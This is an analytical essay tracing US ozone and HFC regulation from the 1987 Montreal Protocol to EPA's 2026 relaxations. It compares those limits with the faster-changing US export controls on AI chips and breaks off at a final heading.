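By that spring the argument was mainly about how far the treaty should go. The American proposal had become a freeze, followed by a 20% cut and then a further 30% cut. Hodel's side opposed the last step, as did the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union. EPA and the State Department thought that stopping at 20% might be worse than no treaty, because governments would believe they had done enough. The lead American negotiator wrote in a briefing memo on 9 June, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, that a meeting in May had "failed to resolve deep agency divisions" (Benedick, 1987).

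By then, President Ronald Reagan's economic advisers had compared the costs and benefits. Their analysis is in *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records. They estimated that the freeze and the 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worth its cost. The estimate was hard to dismiss as the work of environmentalists, because the advisers had started out sceptical of regulation and had left out cataracts and non-fatal skin cancers.

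Reagan heard both sides on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and EPA supported. The documents do not show what persuaded him. Secretary of State George Shultz had intervened privately, and some scholars note that Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol that September. It froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then required cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. It also froze halon consumption from 1992. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0, and Reagan ratified it in April 1988. The treaty was much stronger than Hodel wanted, but it required only about half the cut that Reagan's negotiators had first proposed.

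### Faster phase-outs under George H. W. Bush

The parties tightened the CFC schedule twice while George H. W. Bush was president, in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992.

| Agreement | Cuts in CFCs from 1986 levels | Full phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

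Under the Copenhagen schedule, developed countries had to stop producing CFCs two and a half years before the original treaty would have required them to halve production.

The London meeting also set a phase-out date of 2000 for halons and added the industrial solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the treaty. In Copenhagen the parties moved the halon date to 1994 and the date for both solvents to 1996. They also agreed to freeze methyl bromide from 1995 and set the first limits on HCFCs. Developed countries had to cut HCFCs by 65% by 2010 and phase them out by 2030.

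Congress wrote its own schedule for ending CFC production into the Clean Air Act through amendments that Bush signed on 15 November 1990. American companies had to cut production to 15% below its 1986 level in 1991, to 50% below by 1995, and to zero by 2000. The early cuts went further than the treaty, which required only a freeze in 1991. If the act and the treaty conflicted, the stricter one would apply.

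Bush moved up the CFC phase-out date again before the Copenhagen meeting. In early February 1992 NASA reported record levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine over New England and eastern Canada. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and on 11 February Bush announced that American production of CFCs would stop by the end of 1995. The other parties accepted the same date at the meeting in November.

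### The end of CFC production under Clinton

President Bill Clinton's administration carried out the plan. EPA's *Montreal Protocol* dates the agency's announcement of the full phase-out to 30 November 1993. From 1 January 1996, companies could no longer make or import new CFCs, except for a few uses. EPA also set phase-out dates for individual HCFCs, starting with the most damaging. In 2003, companies had to stop making HCFC-141b, which was used in foams. From 2010, they could not use new supplies of HCFC-22, the usual refrigerant in home air conditioners, in newly made equipment.

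In 1995 two Republicans in Congress introduced bills against the CFC phase-out. Tom DeLay's would have repealed it, and John Doolittle's would have postponed it until 2000, but neither became law.

Motorists could keep using the CFCs in their car air conditioners, and garages could refill the units with stockpiled or recycled gas. The US kept to its phase-out date even though prices rose as those supplies shrank and smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1990s, much of it through Miami.

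The United States postponed its deadline for ending production of methyl bromide, a gas that growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes injected into the soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and diseases. In 1993 EPA had ruled that production must end by 2001, because the Clean Air Act required production of the most damaging chemicals to end within a few years of the agency listing them. The Montreal Protocol gave developed countries until 2005. In October 1998 Congress moved the American deadline to 2005 as well, in a large spending bill that Clinton signed.

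This loosened US law and gave growers four more years. It did not weaken the treaty, whose parties had recently brought their own deadline forward from 2010. American farmers had objected to stopping before their foreign competitors, and under the new date they had to stop at the same time as growers in other developed countries.

### Methyl bromide exemptions from 2003

Methyl bromide use continued after the 2005 phase-out because the treaty allows the parties to exempt "critical uses" when growers have no technically and economically workable alternative. In 2003 President George W. Bush's administration asked for about 9,900 tonnes for 2005, or 39% of what the United States had consumed in 1991. At that time the treaty limited developed countries to 30% of their 1991 level, so the United States was asking to use more after the phase-out than it was then allowed to produce or import.

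Other governments objected, and the parties held a special meeting in Montreal in March 2004. They approved about 8,900 tonnes for American growers but allowed only about 7,700 tonnes of new production and imports, equal to the existing 30% limit. The rest had to come from stocks. They approved more uses later that year, which took the total for 2005 to about 9,550 tonnes.

The exemptions shrank as growers adopted other fumigants and methods. The approved amount fell to about 5,360 tonnes for 2008, 2,060 for 2011 and 235 for 2016, the last year for which the United States received an exemption. By then the exemptions covered only strawberries in California and cured pork.

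These exemptions are the strongest evidence against the claim of steady tightening. Most of the delay came after the treaty's deadline and at the request of the US government, which had already obtained four extra years from Congress. But the exempted amounts fell every year after 2005, under both Bush and Barack Obama, and the United States did not ask to restore any of the lost use. The treaty also exempts methyl bromide that exporters use for quarantine or to kill pests in goods before shipping, and that use continues.

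### CFC inhalers

Asthma inhalers were another exception. Many used CFCs to push the medicine out, and the parties let the United States continue making or importing CFCs for them after 1995. In the late 1990s the amounts were on the order of 1% of US CFC consumption in 1986.

The Food and Drug Administration ended the exemption for each medicine once it judged that patients had suitable replacements. Sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, the most widely used asthma drug, stopped at the end of 2008, and sales of the last CFC inhalers stopped at the end of 2013. Patients often paid more for the replacements because companies held patents on the new inhalers and the cheap generic versions had used CFCs.

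The inhaler exemption ended slowly, but it was not a reversal. The government had planned for it before the CFC ban took effect, and it applied to a small and shrinking group of products. Most replacements used HFCs, so inhalers needed special treatment again when the United States began to limit HFCs.

### The 2007 agreement on HCFCs

The Bush administration sought exemptions for methyl bromide while pressing other countries to give up HCFCs sooner. The parties agreed to do so in Montreal in September 2007, on the treaty's twentieth anniversary.

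For developed countries, the main change was to the 2010 limit on HCFCs, which required a cut of 75% instead of 65%. This lowered the US limit from about 5,330 tonnes to 3,810, weighted by damage to ozone. Developing countries accepted larger changes, agreeing to freeze consumption in 2013 instead of 2016 and to end nearly all of it by 2030 instead of 2040. The United States already had to phase out HCFCs, so it gave up relatively little in return for faster cuts in countries where consumption was growing quickly.

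### HFCs under Obama and in Trump's first term

Some of the HFCs that replaced CFCs and HCFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. In October 2016, after years of proposals from the United States and others, the parties agreed to limit HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. It requires most developed countries to cut them by 10% from 2019, 40% from 2024, 70% from 2029, 80% from 2034 and 85% from 2036. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment.

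Obama left office without sending the Kigali Amendment on HFCs to the Senate. His administration had tried to limit HFCs under the Clean Air Act, through a 2015 rule that banned them in certain products and a 2016 rule that required owners of large cooling systems to repair leaks. In 2017 a federal appeals court struck down part of the 2015 rule. It held that the section of the act EPA had relied on did not let the agency make companies replace HFCs if they had already stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals.

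In April 2018, under the first Trump administration, EPA announced that it would stop applying the HFC bans, including the parts that the judges had left standing. It withdrew the leak repair rule for HFCs in 2020. Law360's *NRDC, States Fight EPA Rollback Of Hydrofluorocarbons Rule* reported that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and several states had challenged such changes in court. In April 2020 the appeals court ruled that EPA should have consulted the public before suspending the bans.

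EPA had stopped applying a rule before repealing it, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, but EPA lost in court.

### The HFC law of December 2020

On 27 December 2020, Trump signed a much stronger limit, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act. It requires EPA to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 85% by 2036. After the first step, its cuts follow the timetable of the Kigali Amendment, which the United States had not ratified at the time.

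Trump's signature is weak evidence that he supported the policy. Congress had put the act into a bill that also funded the government and paid for coronavirus relief, so he could not have vetoed it without vetoing the rest.

Under the act, a company needs consumption allowances to import HFCs and both production and consumption allowances to make them. EPA issues each year's allowances by 1 October of the year before, and unused allowances expire. An allowance is not a property right under the act, so EPA can take allowances away from companies that break the rules.

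Each gas counts in proportion to its warming effect. According to the text in U.S. Code's *American innovation and manufacturing* (2020), a tonne of HFC-134a, common in older car air conditioners, counts as 1,430 tonnes, and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675. The 2026 consumption limit is 181.5 million weighted tonnes. If companies bought only HFC-134a, they could buy about 127,000 actual tonnes:

181,500,000 ÷ 1,430 ≈ 126,900

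A company that switches to HFC-32 can therefore sell about twice as much refrigerant with the same allowances.

Congress guaranteed allowances for six uses for the first five years, including inhalers, computer chip etching and essential military equipment. These allowances come out of the national limit, so a larger share for one use leaves less for everyone else. Earlier exemptions for CFC inhalers and methyl bromide instead allowed extra production after the phase-out date. For 2027, EPA has also set aside allowances for a million weighted tonnes in case a health emergency raises demand for inhalers, according to EPA's *HFC Allowances*. That is less than 0.6% of the consumption limit, and the agency plans to distribute any that inhaler makers do not need.

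### Ratification and new rules under Biden

The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. It needed two-thirds of the senators voting, or 64 votes, and passed because 21 Republicans joined the Democrats. Before the final vote, senators agreed 96 to 0 that China should no longer count as a developing country under the treaty, which gives developing countries later deadlines. President Joe Biden completed the ratification in October.

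Ratification made little difference to the amount of HFCs American companies could buy, because the AIM Act had already set the limits. But ratification committed the United States by treaty, so a later Congress that repealed the act would put the country in breach.

Biden's EPA added rules on HFC use to reduce demand as the supply of new HFCs fell. In October 2023 it restricted the gases in more than 40 types of products and equipment, mostly by setting a maximum global warming potential (GWP), the warming effect of a gas compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2024 it brought back leak repair requirements for many cooling systems.

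### What EPA relaxed in May 2026

In March 2025, under the second Trump administration, EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2023 restrictions. It published the final changes in May 2026, and they took effect on 27 July. The table lists the main changes, from EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026).

| Equipment | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| New supermarket systems | GWP limit of 150 or 300 from 2027 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
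| Remote condensing units in food shops | 150 or 300 from 2026 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cold storage warehouses | 150 or 300 from 2026 | 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Certain cooling equipment in chip factories | Restrictions from 2026 or 2028 | Restrictions from 2030 |
| Laboratory centrifuges and shakers | Restrictions from 2026 | Restrictions from 2028 |
| Home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Deadline for installing them | No deadline |

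The temporary limit of 1,400 for supermarkets is about nine times as high as the stricter of the two limits it replaced. It is just high enough to allow two common HFC blends, R-448A (with a GWP of nearly 1,390) and R-449A (nearly 1,400), but it still rules out R-404A, an older refrigerant with a GWP of more than 3,900. EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) estimated that R-404A would fall from 13% of the refrigerant in new commercial systems in 2025 to zero in 2030, while the two newer blends would rise from 31% to 47%. Supermarkets will therefore move to less harmful gases under the 2026 rule, but more slowly than the Biden administration intended.

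EPA justified the changes mainly by the cost of living. It expected supermarkets to pass on almost all their savings, because they operate on margins of 1% to 2%. But it estimated the savings across all affected industries at $56 million a year, or only about 16 cents per American. It also acknowledged that higher demand could raise the price of HFCs for everyone else. The case for giving chip factories more time was stronger. EPA said some of them could not have met the original deadline with existing technology, and a production delay could have cost far more than the cooling equipment.

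The environmental harm also appears modest. Resnick's *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* reports EPA's estimate that the changes would add emissions equivalent to 68.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2050. This is less than 40% of the HFC consumption that the law allows in 2026 alone. Total emissions may rise by less than EPA estimates if the national limit is binding, because supermarkets would then have to get some of their extra HFCs from other users, recycling or stocks.

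In the same month EPA proposed another relaxation, which would exempt refrigeration units used in transport from the 2024 leak rule, and it planned to reconsider the rule more broadly (Holland & Knight, 2026). EPA had imposed leak repair requirements for HFCs under Obama, withdrawn them under Trump and imposed them again under Biden. Its policy on leak repair has changed direction about as often as US policy on chip exports.

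### Lawsuits from both sides

By late July 2026, opponents had filed five challenges to the May rule with the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*.

Industry groups were the first to sue, starting with three associations of distributors and contractors that challenged the looser limits for supermarkets, food shops and cold storage on 24 June. PHCC, which represents plumbing and cooling contractors, argued that EPA was increasing demand for HFCs while the law was reducing their supply (PHCC 2026). Its members could face shortages when they repair existing air conditioners. Two more trade groups, including the main association of equipment manufacturers, sued the next day. Many manufacturers had already invested in equipment that met the 2023 limits and stood to lose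 sales to companies that had not.

NRDC filed its own case on 20 July, and 18 states, the District of Columbia and New York City did the same the next day. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison sues Trump Administration over rule that weakens regulation* (2026) said the changes would illegally increase HFCs.

Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that Vice-President JD Vance had visited in 2025, sued for the opposite reason. The company, which makes industrial refrigeration systems, thought the new limits for cold storage were still too strict. McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, described the dispute in November, when the challenges were still pending. Alta preferred the 2026 rule to the one it replaced, so it had also asked to help defend EPA against the other industry groups.

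### The phase-down schedule fixed in law

None of these changes altered the total amount of HFCs that companies may produce or import. Congress wrote those limits into the AIM Act as percentages and ordered EPA to keep the country within them. The act lets EPA speed up the schedule in response to a petition, but gives it no matching power to slow the schedule down.

| Years | Consumption limit, share of baseline | Limit, million weighted tonnes |
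|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 60% | 181.5 |
| 2029–2033 | 30% | 90.8 |
| 2034–2035 | 20% | 60.5 |
| 2036 onwards | 15% | 45.4 |

The equipment rules are different. Under the act, EPA "may" restrict HFCs in particular uses after considering costs and the availability of substitutes. A new administration can therefore revise those restrictions through an ordinary regulation, as long as it follows the required procedure and gives adequate reasons.

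The second Trump administration has continued to apply the schedule. EPA issued allowances for 2027 on 1 October 2026, and during the summer and autumn it penalised some companies by withholding or revoking their allowances. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the agency's powers, leaving in place a ruling that upheld how EPA had carried out the act, according to *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* (Kurt, 2026).

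The schedule will be harder to keep from 2029, when the limit halves. Supermarkets can still install systems with a GWP of up to 1,400 for three years after that, and those systems will need refills for much longer. If HFC prices rise sharply, Congress may face pressure to change the schedule. The 2026 delays did not change it, but they make such pressure more likely.

### Results in US consumption

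In 1986 the United States consumed about 306,000 tonnes of CFCs, weighted by damage to ozone, which was more than a quarter of the world total. By 1996 reported consumption had fallen by roughly 99%, though the true fall was somewhat smaller because that figure leaves out smuggled CFCs. The limit on HCFCs has also fallen, from about 15,240 weighted tonnes in 1996 to 76 since 2020, and American consumption has stayed within it.

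HFC consumption has been below the legal limit every year so far. The figures are in millions of tonnes, weighted by warming effect, and the 2025 figures are preliminary.

| Year | Limit | Consumption | Stocks at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 273.5 | 255.4 | 380.3 |
| 2023 | 273.5 | 255.3 | 348.5 |
| 2024 | 181.5 | 171.8 | 286.8 |
| 2025 | 181.5 | 170.1 | 278.5 |

HFC consumption in 2025 was about 45% lower than the comparable figure for 2020. But companies had stockpiled HFCs before the limits began, and they can use these stocks later without allowances. The net supply of HFCs rose from 309 million weighted tonnes in 2020 to 461 million in 2021, the last year without a limit.

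The stocks reduced the effect of the first large cut. In 2024 they fell by 61.7 million tonnes, so companies could supply about 234 million tonnes to customers, well above the year's limit. In 2025 the stocks fell by only 8.3 million tonnes, and supply dropped to about 178 million. The remaining stocks equal about a year and a half of consumption at the current limit, although some may be the wrong gases for future needs.

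The limits also do not cover HFCs inside imported equipment. An American factory needs allowances for the HFCs it puts into a new air conditioner, but an importer needs none for an air conditioner filled abroad. EPA expects that the United States imports more of this equipment than it exports, so official consumption probably understates how much HFC Americans use, though the agency does not know by how much.

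The separate limit on production has had little effect. Companies made 134.5 million weighted tonnes in 2025, far below the limit of 229.5 million, because they also need consumption allowances for everything they make, and those allowances are scarcer.

### Results in the ozone layer

Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the stratosphere over Antarctica peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The size of the hole in any single year also depends on the weather, so the slow decline in these chemicals is better evidence of recovery than one small hole.

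The most recent full UN assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments keep their current policies. The next assessment is due for submission on 31 December 2026, according to a timetable from the US agency NOAA.

EPA has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That is about twice what Reagan's advisers expected in 1987, when they were considering a 50% cut rather than a full phase-out. Both numbers come from models of what would have happened without limits, so they are much less certain than the measured fall in the chemicals.

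These gains took a long time to appear because CFCs break down slowly. CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant in American cars, lasts about a century in the atmosphere. Some of the gas that leaked from those cars before 1996 will still be destroying ozone when the Antarctic hole is expected to close.

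## Why ozone limits held while chip limits changed

An act of Congress and a treaty both fix the phase-out dates for CFCs and HCFCs, while BIS can loosen a chip control on its own, sometimes without publishing anything. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also had a commercial reason to accept limits because it expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, whereas Nvidia loses sales each time the government restricts a chip. Chip controls also deny something valuable to a rival country, so a president can offer to relax them in a negotiation.

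### What it takes to loosen a chip control

The Export Control Reform Act sets no limit on how powerful an exported chip may be. BIS chooses the thresholds, and 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) lets it do so without consulting the public first. The same provision exempts most export control work from sections 701 to 706 of title 5, which let people challenge an agency's decision in court. A company can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it cannot make the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary.

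The one check Congress kept is § 4821(c), which requires the president to tell two congressional committees in advance about any proposed amendment to the export regulations and explain the reasons. The provision sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to block the change. It also applies only to amendments. The government restricted the H20 by letter, later licensed its export, and stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, all without amending the regulations.

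The previous export control law, from 1979, had the same exemptions. But § 4615(b) of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also said Congress wanted officials to propose new controls for public comment "to the extent practicable". Congress did not repeat this in § 4821. The old wording would not have helped much in 2025 anyway, because it covered regulations that imposed controls, not decisions to relax them.

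### What it takes to loosen an ozone limit

Congress wrote the phase-out dates into Title VI of the Clean Air Act. Section 7671c(b) of title 42 of the U.S. Code bans nearly all production of CFCs from 2000, and § 7671d(b) bans production of HCFCs from 2030 (*Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, 2015). EPA cannot avoid the CFC date by taking a chemical off the list, because § 7671a(c)(4) forbids it to remove any of the original CFCs, halons and solvents.

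The president can waive the ozone limits only narrowly, even for national security. Under § 7671c(f), the president may exempt one CFC and three halons at particular sites or on particular ships, but only if no adequate substitute exists and the treaty allows it. Each exemption lasts at most a year, and the president must notify Congress within 30 days.

EPA has much more freedom to tighten the limits. Section 7671e requires it to speed up a phase-out if it finds that the science may make this necessary or that substitutes make it practicable, or if the parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted a faster schedule. Anyone may petition EPA to act, and the agency must grant or deny the petition within 180 days.

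Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets the procedure for changing the treaty's limits. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The adjustment then binds every party, normally six months after official notification. The process therefore usually takes at least a year, compared with the five weeks between Trump's post about the H200 and the rule that implemented it.

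Congress linked the act to the treaty in a way that favours stricter limits. It defined the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments (§ 7671(9)), so a stricter schedule becomes part of US law without a new vote. If the act and the treaty conflict, the "more stringent provision shall govern" (§ 7671m(b), in FindLaw's copy of the law). The act would still ban American companies from making CFCs even if the treaty's parties agreed to bring them back. If Congress repealed that ban, the treaty would still require the United States to keep production at zero.

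The limits on HCFCs come mainly from the Montreal Protocol. The Clean Air Act froze production only from 2015, by which time the protocol required developed countries to have cut consumption by 90%.

Article 19 of the Montreal Protocol lets a party withdraw on one year's notice. A US president could probably give that notice without the Senate's consent, although the Supreme Court has never settled the question. The Clean Air Act and the AIM Act would remain in force after withdrawal. American companies could also lose export markets, because Article 4 requires the parties to ban trade in the listed chemicals with any country outside the treaty, unless they decide that it is complying anyway. A government that stays in the treaty cannot exempt a favoured industry, because Article 18 forbids reservations.

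| Control | Who can loosen it | Minimum steps in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for the H20 | BIS | Approve applications |
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS | Tell staff not to enforce it |
| Review policy for the H200 | BIS | Notify two committees and publish a final rule |
| HFC limits for particular equipment | EPA | Propose a rule, consider comments and give reasons that can survive a lawsuit |
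| CFC, HCFC and HFC schedules | Congress | Pass a new act, and change or leave the treaty |

### Gaps in the ozone law

US ozone policy was least steady where the law gave officials the most discretion. In 1998 Congress delayed the methyl bromide ban and told EPA to follow the treaty's schedule as of 21 October that year and to be no stricter (§ 7671c(h)). It also allowed EPA to exempt "critical uses" (§ 7671c(d)(6)), and growers kept using the gas under that exemption until 2016.

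The parties required a country to take account of its existing stocks and do everything feasible to reduce its use before allowing new production under those exemptions. The environmental group NRDC sued EPA for ignoring these conditions in 2005. The agency had allowed the maximum amount of new production, although American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the total approved for the year. An expert for NRDC estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

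The D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges agreed that the group could sue, because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer as a result of EPA's rule. But they held that decisions on exemptions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not law that an American court could enforce. Otherwise, they reasoned, an international body might be able to make US law without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. Adjustments to the protocol have a stronger legal position because Congress included them in the Clean Air Act's definition of the treaty.

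Congress has also loosened Title VI. Besides the 1998 change, it amended § 7671d in 2011 to let companies keep using some HCFCs to put out fires in non-residential settings. Both changes were narrow, but they show that a limit set by statute lasts only as long as Congress wants to keep it.

### DuPont's interest in a ban

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs in the 1970s, when it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. By September 1986 it supported international limits. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that the company had commercial reasons to change its mind, in addition to the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation.

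CFCs had become a poor business. When the United States banned them in most spray cans, European companies kept selling them for that use, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. This left them with too much capacity, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade.

The substitutes looked more profitable than CFCs because producers expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. Few rivals could match the difficult chemistry and the hundreds of millions of dollars of investment needed to make them. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because refrigerant was a small part of their costs, but they had no reason to pay it while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont therefore needed governments to create the market by limiting CFCs, and it needed the limits to cover its European competitors too.

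The company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten.

DuPont's spending on CFC substitutes rose and fell with its expectations of regulation. It spent about $70 million in the late 1970s, then stopped funding the work in the early 1980s, when new limits seemed unlikely. It revived the programme in 1986 and spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Thirteen producers shared the cost of safety tests while competing to bring products to market. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12, before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

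Governments agreed in June 1990 to end CFC production altogether. Falkner argues that governments could tighten the treaty because companies had shown what was technically possible, a point missing from accounts in which regulation forced companies to innovate. His argument also explains some of the resistance to tighter limits. DuPont had invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while its British rival ICI had moved more decisively to HFCs. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs faster than the United States did.

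DuPont says it decided to phase out CFCs because of the science. In March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace quotes this statement in *Du Pont*, its critical case study of the company. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone was declining, and DuPont promised to phase out CFCs. It later reminded Congress that it had made this promise more than two years before the treaty required a phase-out. Greenpeace thought DuPont's aim was to dominate the market for replacements.

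Both explanations fit the timing. The panel's report seems to have triggered the announcement, and the investment in substitutes made it affordable. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, said of the commercial side in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The company also later supported the phase-out of HFCs.

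### Why Nvidia opposes limits

Nvidia's position is closer to that of American CFC producers after the spray can ban. The US government restricts Nvidia's sales to China, while Huawei faces no such limit there. Harvey Jones, chair of Nvidia's board, said in November 2026 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

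Nvidia developed substitutes for its restricted chips, including the A800 and H20. But these were weaker versions of products its customers already wanted, so Nvidia could not charge more for them the way DuPont could for HFCs. The US government restricted the A800 about a year after Nvidia introduced it, whereas companies sold HFCs for about 25 years before the Montreal Protocol limited them.

Each chip Nvidia designed to comply with the limits also gave it more to lose if the government tightened them. By April 2025 it had billions of dollars tied up in H20s and parts, which made that month's restriction much more expensive for the company than an earlier one would have been. By contrast, CFC producers that had built factories for substitutes stood to lose money if governments allowed CFCs again.

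Some American companies benefit from chip controls. AI developers face weaker Chinese competition, and American cloud companies can avoid some of the November 2026 licence requirements. But Chinese chipmakers have the most to gain from keeping Nvidia out of China, and they have influence in Beijing and almost none in Washington.

### The CFC tax and the charges on chips

Congress also taxed CFCs, under sections 4681 and 4682 of the Internal Revenue Code. From January 1990 companies paid $1.37 a pound, multiplied by the chemical's ozone damage relative to CFC-11. By 1995 the rate was $5.35. EPA had given existing producers their allowances for free, so without the tax they would have kept all the extra profit when the limits raised prices.

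The tax could bring in a lot of money. In 1995 the treaty let the United States consume a quarter of the roughly 306,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs it had consumed in 1986. With 2,205 pounds in a tonne, the most the tax could have raised at the full rate was:

306,000 × 0.25 × 2,205 × $5.35 ≈ $900 million

The actual amount was lower because some uses were charged a reduced rate or nothing. Nearly all of this income disappeared in 1996, when production for most uses had to stop.

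The CFC tax therefore earned money only when companies sold the restricted product, just like the 15% and 25% charges on chips. But Congress and the treaty had already capped the quantity being taxed, so the Treasury could not earn more by letting companies sell more. The tax also made CFCs more expensive, which gave buyers another reason to switch to substitutes. The chip charges, by contrast, came with permission to export, and the administration that would receive the money also decides how many licences to grant.

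The charges give officials a reason to keep approving exports, but probably not a strong one. The administration decided to license the H20 in July 2025, before it negotiated the 15% charge. Even the $600 million that the tariff might have raised in Nvidia's best quarter is tiny next to federal spending. The charges may matter more as a precedent. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democrat in the House, warned that by imposing them the administration was telling China and US allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", as Gordon reported.

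### Reciprocity and bargaining

A country that cuts its use of CFCs protects people everywhere, including its own citizens. No foreign government had a reason to offer Washington concessions to let Americans use more of them. US chip controls withhold something China wants, so Beijing can offer concessions to have them relaxed. In 2025, it could offer to ease its own limits on rare earth exports.

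In ozone talks, countries usually bargained over how much each side would cut, as in the 2007 agreement on HCFCs. The treaty's terms encouraged such exchanges. Article 5 gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet the early limits, and Article 10 set up a fund, financed by richer countries, to pay the agreed extra costs of compliance.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade bans were just as important. Once most large economies had joined, a country outside the treaty could not easily buy the chemicals or sell products containing them. Each new member made staying out more expensive, so governments did not have to rely on one another's goodwill.

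Chip controls have no similar mechanism. The United States can threaten countries that let chips through to China, but complying gains those countries little besides continued access to American chips. China loses from the controls no matter how many countries take part.

Negotiators can also impose a control to trade it away, which may explain Washington's short-lived block on chip design software in 2025. This can be sensible, but the other side then learns to treat every control as negotiable, including those officials mean to keep.

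Shared limits do not always last, however. CoCom's members agreed on common export controls for decades, then dropped most of them within a few years once they no longer feared the Soviet Union.

### Why expectations matter

Governments struggle to keep promises that they can easily break. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by binding itself to a rule. In one of their examples, a government says that it will not build flood defences on a flood plain. People build houses there anyway, because they know that once there are enough houses, protecting them will be the government's best choice.

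DuPont stopped its research on CFC substitutes when it doubted that governments would extend the limits. Heckert later explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" with cheaper CFCs. A schedule that companies believed in gave them a reason to invest, and their investment made the schedule cheaper to meet.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik reached a related conclusion in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted because it changed the industry so much that few companies could go back. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions, but Congress gradually added new ones because no strong group had an interest in keeping the tax code simple.

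US limits on HFCs fit Patashnik's account. When EPA relaxed its equipment rules in 2026, some companies that had prepared for the stricter version went to court to defend it. Nothing similar happened when the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it.

### Are the two problems too different to compare?

The most serious objection is that predictable limits encourage companies to develop substitutes, which further the aim of an ozone limit but defeat the aim of a chip limit. A lasting CFC limit encouraged DuPont to invest in replacements, and a good replacement helps to achieve the treaty's aim because customers no longer need the harmful product. A lasting chip control likewise gives Huawei more reason to invest, but a good Chinese replacement for Nvidia's chips gives China the computing power that Washington wanted to deny it.

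This objection is a good reason not to expect chip controls to last for decades, or to model them on a treaty that almost every country has joined. But it does not explain why the government restricted the H20 and then licensed it within four months, since Huawei did not catch up with the chip in that time. The legal comparison also still holds, because Congress can require officials to follow a procedure whatever the purpose of the control.

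US law on nuclear exports shows that Congress can keep a president from quickly lifting a control aimed at other governments. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to open civilian nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Atomic Energy Act didn't allow this without an exemption, which Congress passed in 2006 before approving the final agreement in 2008. The process took more than three years and gave opponents two chances to stop or change the deal.

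### Is it better for chip rules to change quickly?

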